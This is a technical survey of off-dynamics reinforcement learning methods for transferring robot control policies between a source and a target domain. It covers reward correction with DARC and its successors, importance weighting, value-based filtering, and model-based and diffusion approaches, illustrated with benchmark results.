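In the archery task, the wind drift f has a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 1 in the outdoor source, against 0 and 0.3 in the indoor target. The reward is minus the distance by which the arrow misses. The wind acts in the same way at every angle, so the correction depends only on the drift:

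Δr = ln(1/0.3) − f²/(2 × 0.3²) + (f − 1)²/2

The correction adds about 1.7 points when the wind does not move the arrow, because calm air is typical indoors. It subtracts 4.4 points for a drift of 1 metre and 47 for a drift of 3 metres. Averaged over the outdoor wind, the correction is about −9.4 points.

That average is the same at every angle because the archer cannot influence the wind. Adding the same amount to every angle's average reward does not change which angle is best, so an archer who maximises the average corrected reward still aims at −0.8°, the best outdoor angle.

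Eysenbach and colleagues found that the average gave no meaningful result here. They plotted a different quantity, the log-mean-exponential:

J(θ) = log E_source[exp(r + Δr)]

The factor exp(Δr) equals p_target/p_source, so it weights each outdoor shot by how likely its drift is indoors relative to outdoors. A calm shot gets a weight of 5.5, and a shot that drifts 1 metre gets 0.013. The weighted average over outdoor shots equals the average over indoor shots, so J(θ) = log E_target[exp(r)], and the best angle is 0°.

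| Aim | Average of r + Δr, outdoors | Log-mean-exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8° | −10.2 | −0.93 |
| 0° | −10.6 | −0.22 |

The average is always a lower bound on the log-mean-exponential, and the researchers suggest that it may fail because this bound is loose. Here the gap is about ten points. The gap matters because it also changes the ranking: the average is a constant −9.4, which gives no information about where to aim.

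DARC itself maximises the average, because soft actor-critic does. The archery plot therefore shows that the classifiers can estimate Δr correctly, but DARC would still have aimed into the wind. A correction steers the policy only when the mismatch depends on the policy's actions, either directly or through the states they lead to. A dead joint meets this condition very well, because the mismatch disappears when the policy stops using the joint. Stronger gravity meets it less well, because it pulls on a jumping robot whatever the motors do. The correction can discourage jumping but cannot help the robot learn to land.

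### The 2020 experiments

The main tests used four tasks. In three of them the arm, cheetah or ant had a dead joint, and in the fourth the cheetah had a wall behind it. In the wall task, Eysenbach and colleagues took one target step for every thirty source steps instead of every ten.

"Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning" compared DARC with eight alternatives. Three used plain reinforcement learning, trained either in the source, in the target, or in the target with ten times as many updates per step. A fourth trained in the source and then continued in the target. A fifth weighted source samples by exp(Δr) instead of correcting their rewards. PETS and MBPO learned a model of the dynamics, and MATL, an earlier method, also changes the reward.

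On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the return that ordinary training in the target eventually reached, using 5 to 10 times fewer target transitions and never training the policy on target experience. This is the strongest evidence for correcting the reward, and it was clearest on the harder tasks. According to Eysenbach, all the alternatives did poorly on the broken ant and the wall task. The model-learning methods worked on the arm and the cheetah but not the ant, which fits the argument that classifying a 111-number state is easier than predicting it.

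On the easier broken-arm and broken-cheetah tasks, training in the source and then continuing in the target did as well as DARC. On the arm, even training in the target alone worked quite well with ten times as many updates. Three seeds per task are also too few to tell whether small differences between methods are real.

The dead-joint tasks suit DARC unusually well because the source robot can do everything the damaged one can, and the policy can avoid the mismatch by not using the joint that is broken in the target. The researchers found that DARC worked best when the source allowed many ways to complete a task and only some of them failed in the target. The wall task is a partial exception, since bouncing off a wall is possible only in the target. DARC still succeeded there, probably because a good policy never needs to bounce.

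Two further experiments test the mechanism. In the first, the researchers removed the classifier for state and action, and performance fell considerably, as the calculation with the hard push would suggest. In the second, they trained the policy for the broken arm without the correction at first, and Δr fell. Once they switched the correction on, Δr rose, and after about a million steps it reached zero, which means the classifiers could no longer distinguish the arm's source movements from target ones. The return in the target also began to rise only after the switch, which suggests that the policy was not merely fooling the classifiers.

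The humanoid test isolates the correction because the task reward is zero. A fall can be followed by another step only in the source, so Δr penalises falling. With the correction, the humanoid learned to stay upright for nearly all of the 300 steps, while policies trained on the zero reward alone fell immediately.

### Why the classifiers need the action

Three years earlier, *Mutual Alignment Transfer Learning* (MATL; Wulfmeier, Posner and Abbeel, 2017) had already used a classifier to shape rewards. MATL trains one policy in the simulator and another on the robot at the same time. A single classifier predicts which of the two produced a sequence of states, and each policy gets extra reward for making its states look like the other's. The classifier receives no actions, which was reasonable for this purpose because the robot may need different actions to pass through the same states, and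 the states describe the task.

The omission matters when states alone do not reveal a difference in the physics. Eysenbach and colleagues built a grid with one square where the commands "up" and "down" have opposite effects in the source and the target. They collected data with a policy that chose commands at random. This policy moves up and down from that square equally often in both domains, so a classifier that receives only states finds no difference. A classifier that also receives the command can detect that "up" led down, which happens only in the target.

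DARC succeeded in 80% of trials and MATL in none. DARC cannot learn the reversed controls, because they never occur in the source. But Δr penalizes moving up or down from that square, so the policy can learn a route that avoids those moves. The researchers designed this grid to expose MATL's weakness, so we can infer little about ordinary robots from the size of the gap. But DARC also did better than MATL on all four robot tasks.

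MATL has its own advantage, which is that it can guide a policy's training in the target when feedback there is limited. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested a hopper whose only feedback in the target was a penalty for falling. Training with that penalty alone produced very little movement, since standing still is the safest way not to fall. Adding a reward for resembling the simulated hopper led it to move forward.

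### Fixed datasets and real robots

DARC needs to act in both domains. *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) adapts it to previously recorded data. It trains the two classifiers on a source dataset and a smaller target dataset, corrects the source rewards once, and passes both datasets to an existing offline algorithm. *DARA* defines Δr with the opposite sign from DARC and subtracts it, so the effect is the same. Unlike in DARC, the policy also learns from the target transitions.

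In one example, an ant's right back leg can swing about 30° either way in the source and 15° in the target. Along a recorded source run, the correction turned negative at the moments in the stride when the leg moved in ways the restricted joint could not.

In the main tests, the target was a standard robot and the source had a different body mass. Liu and colleagues kept a tenth of the target data and added a full source dataset. The table gives normalised scores with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions the data do not support. "Medium-replay" data come from the training history of a medium policy, and "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert runs.

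| Robot and data | All target data | 10% of target data | 10% plus source, uncorrected | 10% plus source, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 58.0 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 59.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 48.6 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 98.7 | 59.7 | 53.6 | 99.7 |
| Walker, medium | 79.2 | 42.9 | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 26.7 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 111.0 | 49.5 | 63.5 | 93.3 |

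The hopper's medium-expert result is the strongest evidence for the method. Adding uncorrected source data made the policy worse than training on the small target dataset alone, but with the correction it did as well as a policy trained on the full target dataset. On the walker's medium data, the source data were just as useful without the correction. On both medium-replay datasets, the correction recovered a few points, but the policy still did worse than with no source data. Correcting the reward can remove much of the harm from mismatched data, but it does not guarantee that adding the data will help.

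The correction also works when the target recordings contain no rewards. Liu and colleagues had such recordings from a real four-legged robot, which could not measure its position. They trained a policy only on simulated data with corrected rewards, then ran it on the real robot over stairs. With medium-quality data, the average distance covered per episode rose from 0.85 without the correction to 1.35 with it. The gains on two better datasets were smaller, a little over 20%.

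An earlier method, DARS, uses no task rewards in either domain. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Dynamics-Aware Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) let a probing policy explore the source and turn its varied runs into goals. A second policy learns to reach these goals. One part of its reward is higher when the states it reaches make the intended goal easy to identify. The other part is the classifier correction, which steers the policy away from ways of reaching the goal that would not be possible in the target.

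In two of the DARS tests, a simulated humanoid had to keep its balance in the target, once while blocks struck it from a fixed direction and once with some of its joints broken. In both, DARS learned a steadier stance than a comparable method that trained in the source and then continued in the target. A correction can help even against blows that arrive whatever the robot does, despite what the archery example might suggest, because how far a blow moves the body can depend on its posture, which the policy controls.

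The researchers also broke the left hind leg of a real four-legged robot and counted the hours of real-world interaction, including manual resets, that the robot needed to learn a usable skill.

| Skill | DARS | Simulator, then real robot | Real robot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving forwards and backwards | 3 hours | More than 6 | More than 6 |
| Keeping balance | 1 hour | 4 | More than 6 |

### How strongly to correct

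DARC's derivation gives the correction Δr a weight of 1, but the appropriate weight depends on the reward's units. Δr is a logarithm, while the reward may be in metres per second. Measuring speed in centimetres per second would multiply the task reward by a hundred and leave the correction with almost no effect. Liu and colleagues make the weight explicit by dividing the reward by a temperature η in the desired distribution. Multiplying through by η gives r + ηΔr in DARC's notation, so a larger η makes the policy more cautious about differences in physics.

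Later methods use very different weights. DARS uses 10, while *MOBODY* (2025), an offline method that learns a dynamics model, still applies DARA's correction to its source data with a weight of 0.1, taken from the ODRL benchmark. The best weight depends on the scale of the rewards and on how much the classifiers blur the difference, and finding it by trial and error uses up target data.

### Penalising the mismatch from the other side

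Adapt-to-Learn, from *Adaptive Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Joshi and Chowdhary, 2021), trains in the target, unlike DARC, which trains in the source and discourages steps that the target would not allow. At every state the target robot reaches, the method sets the source simulator to the same state, applies the action that a good source policy would choose, and records the resulting state. The target policy earns extra reward for ending up close to that state, whatever action it takes to get there.

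This approach suits changes that the robot can compensate for. If a heavier cheetah moves too little for a given torque, it can push harder and still follow the original stride. Joshi and Chowdhary tested changes in mass, gravity, friction and damping on the hopper, walker and cheetah. Their method learned faster than both training from scratch and starting from the source policy's weights.

With a dead motor, however, no command can reproduce the healthy stride. Adapt-to-Learn therefore learns a mixing weight β, which starts at 0.5 and divides the reward between following the source and doing the task. On a cheetah with no power in its front leg, β moved towards zero, so the method largely stopped imitating the source and became ordinary learning in the target. After a slight initial drop, it still outperformed the alternatives. DARC makes more use of the source after such damage, because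 it searches there for a different gait instead of keeping the old one. Adapt-to-Learn also needs much more target data than DARC, because its policy trains entirely in the target.

### Reward correction in 2026

*DADiff* (Chen, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the corrected reward but replaces the classifiers with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. The model learns from target transitions to estimate the noise added to a next state, given the state and action. The method then adds known noise to the next state of a source transition, and the model estimates that noise. The estimate is accurate if the transition would be normal in the target. The errors, summed over many noise levels, give a mismatch d, and the corrected reward is r − λd.

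Because the model is conditioned on the state and action, it needs no second network to correct for differences in how often they occur. Comparing noisy versions of the next state also provides the blurring that DARC gets by adding noise to its inputs. Unlike Δr, d is never negative, so the method gives no bonus for steps typical of the target.

Chen and colleagues tested sixteen tasks on the cheetah, ant, hopper and walker with five seeds each, allowing a million source steps and 100,000 target steps. The diffusion penalty beat the other reward-correcting methods, including DARC, on most tasks. Its improvement averaged 8.7% and was largest, at 42.3%, on a cheetah with a broken back thigh, meaning a joint with a restricted range. Much of the room for improvement on damaged joints was therefore in how to estimate the mismatch, and the basic 2020 idea of correcting the reward still holds up.

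Correcting the reward did poorly on a cheetah with drastically shortened thighs, a hopper with an enlarged head and a hopper with altered friction. Another version of the method did well on the same tasks. It leaves the rewards unchanged, uses the same mismatch d to discard the least suitable source transitions, and trains on the rest together with the target data.

In two of these tasks, Chen and colleagues found that the selected data contained more low-reward steps than the corrected data. They suggest that the policy learns from such steps what to avoid. The archery example suggests another possible cause. A dead or restricted joint affects only some movements, but a changed body or floor affects nearly every step, and a penalty on almost every step gives the policy little indication of what to do instead.

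## Selecting source experience by its use in the target

On the cheetah with shortened thighs, discarding unsuitable source transitions worked better than correcting their rewards. Several methods leave the rewards unchanged and either weight each source transition in training or keep only some of them.

### Importance weights

The standard choice is the importance weight, which compares how likely the recorded next state is in the two domains:

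w(s,a,s') = p_target(s'|s,a) / p_source(s'|s,a)

Multiplying by w turns an average over source outcomes into an average over target outcomes. Suppose a hard push leads to a clean stride 90% of the time in the source and 50% of the time in the target, and otherwise to a stumble. A clean stride then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a stumble gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. With these weights, the two outcomes count equally in the source data, matching the target. Since w equals exp(Δr), it can be computed from DARC's two classifiers.

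Weighting becomes unreliable when the source rarely produces something that is common in the target. If only one push in 1,000 causes a stumble in the source, each stumble gets a weight of 500. In a training batch of 128 such pushes, there is an 88% chance that none is a stumble, and the policy then trains as if stumbling were impossible. When a batch does include one stumble, that stumble carries almost nine-tenths of the total weight. The average over many batches is right, but single updates either ignore stumbles or are dominated by them. Classifier errors also matter more than in DARC, because an error of 2 in Δr changes a corrected reward by 2 but multiplies or divides a weight by 7.4.

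Weighting single steps also leaves part of the shift uncorrected, because the policy still trains in the states the source robot reaches. A full correction would multiply together the weights of all earlier steps in the run, but that product can become very large. Fifty weights of 1.2 multiply to about 9,100. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* compared single-step weights with products over 10 and 50 steps on the cheetah and the walker. The products did worse than single-step weights on both robots, and products over 50 steps did worse than products over 10.

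### Clipping the weights

The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces any weight outside a chosen interval with the nearest endpoint. The DARAIL paper tested three intervals on a cheetah and a walker with a broken source, using the weights to scale the errors from which soft actor-critic learns. With weights between 0.01 and 100, weighted soft actor-critic did about as well as DARAIL on the cheetah. Its returns fell considerably with the other two intervals. Widening the interval to between 0.001 and 1,000 made training much more erratic, and narrowing it to between 0.1 and 10 removed information about the shift. In the stumble example, clipping at 10 makes stumbles count for about 2% of outcomes when they should count for half. The best interval depends on the task, and finding it takes trials in the target.

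With the middle interval, weighting was competitive with reward correction. When the target's gravity was one and a half times normal, the weighted learner outscored DARC by 3,576 to 653 on the cheetah, 2,396 to 1,587 on the ant and 1,369 to 257 on the walker. With a broken source, it beat DARC on the cheetah and the walker but lost on the ant, 2,753 to 4,280.

DARAIL itself uses the same weights but depends less on the interval, because of how they enter its reward:

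R = R̂ + w(r − R̂)

Here r is the source reward, and R̂ is an estimate of it from a network that scores how closely a step resembles the runs being imitated. If r is 5 and R̂ is 4, a weight of 100 gives a reward of 104, whereas weighting r directly would give 500. A bad weight therefore does little damage if R̂ is close to r.

*When to Trust Your Simulator* (Niu, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced H2O, a hybrid of offline and online learning that combines a fixed set of target recordings with unrestricted practice in a simulator. H2O uses importance weights to reduce the influence of simulated transitions that would be unlikely in the target. It clips the weights at 1, so a simulated transition never counts for more than a recorded one. Clipping prevents very large weights but under-represents events that are rare in the simulator. H2O also lowers the Q-values of simulated states and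 actions, most strongly where its classifiers estimate a large difference in dynamics between the simulator and the target.

### Filtering by value

Value-Guided Data Filtering (VGDF), the 2023 method of Xu and colleagues, evaluates a transition by the value of its next state, whereas importance weights and DARC use the next state's likelihood. Each transition moves Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s'), so the next state affects the update only through its value. If a push leaves the source cheetah and the target cheetah in different postures from which they can run equally well, the source transition still moves Q(s,a) towards the right value, even though its physics is wrong for the target.

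The learner cannot put the target robot into an arbitrary source state to see what would happen, so VGDF has to estimate the target's outcome:

1. Seven networks learn from the target transitions to predict the next state. Each gives a mean and a spread rather than a single answer.
2. For a source transition, each network proposes a next state for the same state and action in the target. The Q-function gives the value of each proposal under the current policy.
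3. VGDF fits a normal distribution to the seven values and calculates how likely the value of the real source next state is under it.
4. In each batch, it keeps the 25% of source transitions with the highest likelihood and trains the Q-function on them together with target transitions.

Suppose the seven values average 300 with a standard deviation of 10. A source next state worth 305 scores well, while one worth 340 scores close to zero because it is four standard deviations away. If the standard deviation were 50, even a value of exactly 300 would score lower than 315 does in the first case. The rule therefore tends to drop transitions on which the seven networks disagree, which is sensible when target data are scarce.

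VGDF also uses two policies to collect data. The main policy acts in the target, and a second, more optimistic policy acts in the source. The second policy chooses actions by the higher of two Q-estimates, so that the source data include movements that might be valuable. Removing this policy slowed learning in three of the four environments where this was tested.

### A room that DARC does not leave

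Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid whose layout differs between the source and the target. At four positions, certain moves lead to different squares in the two domains. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, and an episode lasts at most 256 moves. Each method had 500,000 moves in the source and 50,000 in the target.

DARC penalises those moves so heavily that its agent stayed stuck in a room. If the classifiers estimate that a move's outcome is 100 times less likely in the target than in the source, Δr is −4.6. Reaching the goal earns only 1 point, so no route that includes such a move is worth taking.

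In this grid the mismatch is almost harmless, because the squares that the agent reaches in the two domains have similar values in the target. For example, if one square is 20 moves from the goal and the other is 22, their values at γ = 0.99 are 0.82 and 0.80. VGDF can keep such transitions, and its agent learned a route to the goal. The researchers designed the grid to expose the weakness of a one-step penalty, which ignores these values, as Eysenbach and colleagues had designed theirs to expose a weakness of MATL. The grid still shows that the harm from a mismatch depends on the value of the state the agent reaches.

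### Results with locked joints and altered bodies

The main tests used the cheetah, ant, walker and hopper, each with one joint fault and one altered body in the target. The faults were severe, leaving the cheetah's back thigh, two of the ant's hips and the walker's right foot with 1% of their normal range each, compared with 20% at ODRL's hard level. The altered bodies included a cheetah with almost no thighs and a hopper with an enlarged head. Each method used a million source steps and 100,000 target steps, and was run with five random seeds.

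VGDF beat clipped importance weighting on all eight tasks, while DARC was competitive on only two. On four tasks, VGDF matched or exceeded the final return of a policy trained for a million steps in the target. Training in the source and then continuing in the target was a stronger baseline and beat VGDF on two tasks.

The filter seems to have mattered mainly for altered bodies. When the researchers kept every source transition, the method did very well with broken joints but failed with altered bodies. They suggest this is because broken joints cause a smaller shift, but by their own likelihood score, the broken joints were further from the source than the altered bodies on all four robots. The score is useful for ranking transitions within a task, but it does not seem to predict how hard transfer will be.

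The researchers also compared H2O with a version of VGDF that uses recorded source data and adds a term for imitating the recorded actions. Both methods could act in the target for 100,000 steps. The table gives their returns and those of a third method, which draws half of each batch from each domain without filtering.

| Change in the target | No filter | H2O | VGDF with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
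| Cheetah, broken back thigh | 2,439 | 5,761 | 4,834 |
| Hopper, broken joints | 2,607 | 2,435 | 2,785 |
| Walker, broken right leg joint | 709 | 3,743 | 3,000 |
| Cheetah, no thighs | 2,211 | 3,023 | 3,910 |
| Hopper, short feet | 2,144 | 868 | 3,060 |
| Walker, no right thigh | 872 | 2,600 | 3,293 |

H2O performed best on two of the three robots with broken joints, and VGDF performed best on all three with altered bodies. This fits the argument for comparing values. A locked joint leaves many source transitions exactly as they would be in the target, and classifiers can identify them. A missing thigh changes nearly every step, so probability-based weights shrink for almost all transitions, although many of the resulting states may still have about the same value.

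Further tests support selecting source transitions by comparing values rather than by simpler rules. Choosing transitions with high Q-values, regardless of mismatch, did worse on four of the eight tasks. Choosing them by the classifiers' estimate of the dynamics gap did worse in three of the four environments tested.

### Measuring mismatch in a learned representation

In 2024, Lyu, Bai and colleagues proposed another way to measure mismatch, in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch*. Their method, PAR, trains two networks on target transitions only. The first, f, turns a state into a list of numbers called a representation. The second, g, takes that representation and an action and predicts the representation of the next state. For a source transition, the prediction error

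d = ‖g(f(s),a) − f(s')‖²

is small if the step would be normal in the target. PAR subtracts a multiple of d from the source reward, so it penalises transitions as DARC does and does not filter them.

When the simulators have little randomness, DARC's classifiers can produce a huge Δr from a slight difference in physics. PAR's error depends on the distance between the predicted and actual representations, so a slight difference in physics can produce a slight penalty. Like the diffusion penalty that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2026, PAR needs no second network to correct for how often each state and action occurs.

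However, d is also large where target data are scarce. If the target robot has never jumped, g will predict the result of a jump badly even if jumping works identically in both domains. PAR would then discourage jumping only because the target robot has not tried it.

### Adding the quality of the behaviour

A transition can match the target's physics perfectly and still be useless if, for example, it shows a robot flailing at random. Filters that measure only mismatch will keep it. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to VGDF as well, because VGDF measures mismatch by comparing the values of two next states but does not check whether either value is high.

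Their method, DVDF, works with fixed datasets and scores each source transition by

g = λh + (1 − λ)A

h measures how well the dynamics match. It comes from an earlier filter, IGDF, which trains a network to pick out the true next state of a target transition from among next states in the source data. A is the action's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), rescaled to between 0 and 1. It is high when the action is better than the policy's usual choice in that state. With λ = 0.7, a random step with h = 0.9 and A = 0.2 scores 0.69, and an expert step with h = 0.7 and A = 0.9 scores 0.76. DVDF keeps the best-scoring half of each source batch and gives higher scores more weight in training.

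A test on the hopper shows why the second term can matter. Half the source data was random movement by a normal hopper, and half was expert running by a hopper with an enlarged head. The target was the normal hopper, with a small set of medium-quality recordings. IGDF and DVDF each kept 25% of the source data. IGDF kept only random steps, and its policy scored 39. DVDF kept both random and expert steps, and its policy scored 67. Selecting by advantage alone gave a score between the two.

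The main tests reversed VGDF's direction of transfer, going from a source robot with locked joints or an altered body to a normal target robot. Qiao and colleagues compared IGDF with and without the advantage term across four robots and five grades of data. Each row of the table gives the average normalised score over 20 tasks.

| Change in the source | Target data | IGDF | IGDF with DVDF |
|---|---|---|---|
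| Restricted joints | 10% of the standard dataset | 50.1 | 58.2 |
| Altered body | 10% of the standard dataset | 52.0 | 59.9 |
| Restricted joints | 5,000 transitions | 10.9 | 13.8 |
| Altered body | 5,000 transitions | 15.5 | 17.8 |

The gains depended on the data containing good behaviour. On the hopper with restricted joints, the score rose from 11.6 to 60.2 with a mixture of medium and expert data, but fell from 13.0 to 3.3 with random data.

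The advantage comes from the source dataset, so it measures how good an action is for the source robot. An action that suits a hopper with a heavy head may topple a normal one, and only the dynamics term can filter it out. Scores fell when the advantage was weighted too heavily and when it was removed.

### Estimating mismatch locally

A joint with a restricted range changes the physics only in the parts of the stride where it reaches its limit. LoDADA, the method from the February 2026 paper *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimates the mismatch between source and target dynamics separately for different regions of the state space.

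LoDADA groups the next states in the target data into clusters, usually 30 or 50 for the walking robots. It assigns each source transition to the nearest cluster and discards those that lie far from all of them. In each cluster, a classifier learns to distinguish source from target transitions, and its outputs are used to estimate the local KL divergence. LoDADA then keeps 90% of the source transitions in clusters with low divergence, 80% in those with medium divergence and 70% in those with high divergence. In training, it gives more weight to the remaining source transitions that look more like target data. An extra term keeps the policy close to the actions in the target data.

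The local classifiers receive only the state and action, because the next states in a cluster are already similar. They can therefore treat a difference in behaviour as a difference in physics. DARC's second classifier removes this error.

The researchers tested LoDADA on ODRL's 32 gravity and friction tasks, with a million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions. Its average score was 37.7, against 32.7 for the next best method and 28.0 for the offline algorithm it builds on, trained on both datasets without a filter. LoDADA also did well on faults in the robot hand, scoring 64 against the next best method's 52 when the hand had to twirl a pen with moderately restricted finger joints.

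To test the local idea directly, the researchers divided the source data into regions and added a different amount of noise to each. LoDADA averaged 39.3 over 24 tasks, and the next best method averaged 30.4. The test favours LoDADA because the researchers drew the regions with the same clustering procedure that LoDADA uses.

The contribution of the local estimates is less clear. LoDADA scored a total of 316 across eight gravity and friction tasks. The total fell to 299 when a simple distance between transitions replaced the local classifiers, and to 289 when the term that keeps the policy close to the target recordings was removed. About two-thirds of the loss from replacing the classifiers came from one task, the ant at a tenth of normal gravity. Much of LoDADA's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the target robot's recorded behaviour rather than from choosing source data well.

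### Learning the filter from scarce data

All these methods have to learn what target transitions look like from only a few examples, and that shortage is why they need source data. VGDF needs a model of the target and a value function, PAR needs representations, and the others need classifiers or similar networks. An inaccurate filter can discard helpful source transitions and keep misleading ones.

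Xu and colleagues acknowledge that VGDF's models and values can be wrong early in training, but argue that keeping only a quarter of the source data limits the damage. In support, they report that weighting all the source transitions by their likelihood scores did worse in almost all of the eight environments. VGDF also applies no filter for its first 100,000 source steps, while the models are still poor. In a different physics engine, it needed little target data. On a hopper with a thicker torso, it scored 957 with 20,000 target steps and 1,006 with 100,000. The 20,000-step run also used less source data, 200,000 steps instead of a million, so the small loss is not due to the target data alone.

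DVDF avoids part of the problem by learning the advantage from the plentiful source data, but its dynamics term still depends on target data, and the method remains sensitive to how much of it there is. With restricted joints, its average fell from 58.2 to 13.8 when the target set shrank to 5,000 transitions, even though the source dataset stayed at full size. Some of that drop comes from having fewer target transitions to train the policy on, but the source data selected by the filter evidently did not make up for them.

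Dividing the data into clusters leaves each classifier with even less target data. In one of LoDADA's clusters, the classifier had 59 target transitions to compare with 82,304 from the source. The researchers take the classifiers' quick convergence as a sign that the estimates are stable. But low training error is weak evidence with so few examples, because a network can memorise them.

Their tests with less and poorer target data are more informative. On the eight gravity and friction tasks, LoDADA averaged 39.6 with all 5,000 target transitions, 36.7 with half of them and 29.7 with 500. With 5,000 transitions from a random policy, it averaged only 20.0. LoDADA thus did better with 500 transitions of competent movement than with 5,000 of random movement, partly because it also imitates the target recordings. The researchers list sparse coverage, poor target data and little overlap between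 the domains as limitations, and suggest combining LoDADA with methods that generate synthetic target data. Poor recordings are a particular problem after damage, because a robot's first target data then usually show its old gait failing.

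## Modelling the target instead of penalising the mismatch

Penalties and filters steer a policy towards movements that have similar effects in both domains, but the best gait in the target domain may not be among them. At a tenth of normal gravity, for example, long leaps may be the fastest way to travel, but recordings of a robot in normal gravity contain none. *MOBODY* therefore argues that the learner should predict how the target robot would move and train the policy on those predictions.

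### Separate encoders for a healthy and a damaged body

MOBODY learns from two fixed datasets. A state encoder E turns the state s into a list of 16 numbers, z = E(s). An action encoder A takes z and the action a, and outputs a change to that list. A third network, T, turns the result back into an ordinary state:

s' = T(z + A(z, a))

Both domains use the same E and T, but each has its own action encoder, because the same command can have different effects.

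A dead motor shows why this can work. The damaged cheetah moves as the healthy one would under a⁰, the command with the dead motor's number set to zero, so the correct target encoder is

A_target(z, a) = A_source(z, a⁰)

The encoder only has to ignore one of the six numbers. If a full push speeds up the healthy thigh by one unit, A_source outputs that change and A_target outputs no change. T can convert both outputs into postures. With a restricted joint, the effect of a push depends on how close the joint is to its stop. The encoder can represent this dependence because it also receives z.

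Training reduces three differences. The first is between the predicted and the recorded next state. The second is between z + A(z, a) and E(s'), the list for the recorded next state. The third is between T(z) and s, so that a change of zero leaves the robot's state the same.

The paper calls T a shared transition function, but because of these errors it models little of the physics. If T(z) returns s, and z + A(z, a) matches the list for the next state, then A must account for all the movement during the step, including falling and coasting. A_target learns this from target transitions alone. The source data help the method find a good description of postures, but no training term makes the two encoders agree about the five motors that still work.

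### Training on predicted transitions

MOBODY trains seven of these models. From a recorded state, the current policy chooses actions and a model predicts their results for one, two or three steps. Another network predicts the reward, and the method subtracts a penalty from it when the seven models' predictions disagree.

The policy then learns from predicted, target and source transitions together. The source rewards still carry DARA's correction, so the method adds to reward penalties instead of replacing them. The method also pulls the policy towards recorded actions. In the researchers' formula, this pull is stronger in states where the Q-function gives the policy's own action a higher value. They intend it to favour recorded actions that work well in the target, but it does not separate good recorded actions from bad ones.

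MOBODY averaged 44.6 on ODRL's 32 gravity and friction tasks, with 5,000 target transitions and three seeds, and the next best method averaged 30.8. Its lead was largest under strong shifts. When the walker's gravity was five times normal, MOBODY averaged 46 and no other method scored above 6. MOBODY's results in that test varied widely between seeds, however.

On 32 tasks with restricted joints or altered bodies, it averaged 47.3, against 37.7 for the next best method. Its results varied by joint. It scored 57 with the cheetah's thigh joints restricted at the hard level, where no other method exceeded 32, but 19 when the foot joints were restricted instead, below the 32 of an ordinary algorithm trained on both datasets without correction. On eight hand tasks it averaged about 42, slightly less than a reward-correcting method's 44.

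MOPO, an ordinary method that fits a single model to both datasets, came second on the 32 damage and body-shape tasks. It outscored every penalising and filtering method in the comparison, which suggests that even a rough model can be useful after damage. MOPO had no such advantage with altered gravity and friction.

### Generating whole stretches of movement

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, so it can start from pure noise and gradually turn it into new examples that resemble its training data.

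In CEDGE, Yang and colleagues train a diffusion model on source recordings to generate multi-step segments of states and actions. They object that MOBODY predicts one step at a time, so its errors can accumulate. CEDGE's segments are 4 steps long for the cheetah and ant and 32 for the walker and hopper.

Left alone, the model would generate movements of the source robot. CEDGE therefore gives each segment an energy, which is lower for more desirable movements:

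energy = Σ [log p_source(s'|s,a) − log p_target(s'|s,a) − γᵗr + log π_source(a|s)]

The first two terms are DARC's correction with the sign reversed, and CEDGE estimates them with the same pair of classifiers. The third term favours higher reward. The last term keeps an action from appearing often merely because the policy that made the source recordings often chose it.

The model removes the noise in 20 steps, and at each step CEDGE adjusts the states and actions to lower the energy. DARC would reduce the reward for a leap that is implausible under the target's gravity, whereas CEDGE can reshape the leap. CEDGE then keeps the generated segments that fit the target best and have the highest predicted returns, adds them to the target recordings, and trains an ordinary offline algorithm on the combined data.

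On the 32 gravity and friction tasks, CEDGE averaged 47.0, compared with 44.6 for MOBODY. The advantage came from the robots with long segments, the walker and hopper, on which CEDGE averaged 44.2 against 38.7. On the cheetah and ant, it averaged 49.8 against 50.5. This fits the argument about accumulating errors, although the robots also differ in other ways.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether selection alone could explain the gain. They filtered the cheetah's source recordings by the same criteria and trained the same algorithm on them. Training on the generated data gave better results at every filtering level when friction had changed, and at most levels when gravity had changed.

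CEDGE can reuse its diffusion model when the robot changes again, because only the energy terms depend on the target. For a walker with altered gravity, reusing the model cut the computing time from about 9.1 hours to 4.8 hours.

CEDGE's worst failure was the cheetah at half gravity, where it scored 2.5 and MOBODY scored 47. Training on the target recordings alone gave a score of 1.5, while training on the source recordings alone gave 45. CEDGE's final policy never trains on the source recordings themselves, so it could not learn directly from data that were nearly right.

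### Using a generative model only to measure

Chen and colleagues are sceptical of synthetic data because generating it takes extra computation and its quality is hard to guarantee. Their method, DADiff, uses a diffusion model only to measure how far a source transition departs from the target's dynamics.

The measurement follows the path along which a diffusion model would turn noise into the next state. At each level k, the next, less noisy version of the state has a normal distribution whose mean depends on the estimated noise. The KL divergence between source and target at that level is therefore proportional to the squared difference between their noise estimates. DADiff adds these up, with a fixed weight c_k for each level:

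d = Σ_k c_k ‖ε − ε_target(s'_k, s, a, k)‖²

Here s'_k is the recorded next state after DADiff adds noise ε to it, and ε_target is the estimate of that noise by a network trained on target transitions. DADiff needs no source network because the added noise is already known. Only large differences, such as a leg in the wrong place, are visible under heavy noise, while small ones also show under light noise. In the researchers' tests, results improved as the number of noise levels rose to 100 but declined at 200, perhaps because the network could not estimate noise accurately at so many levels.

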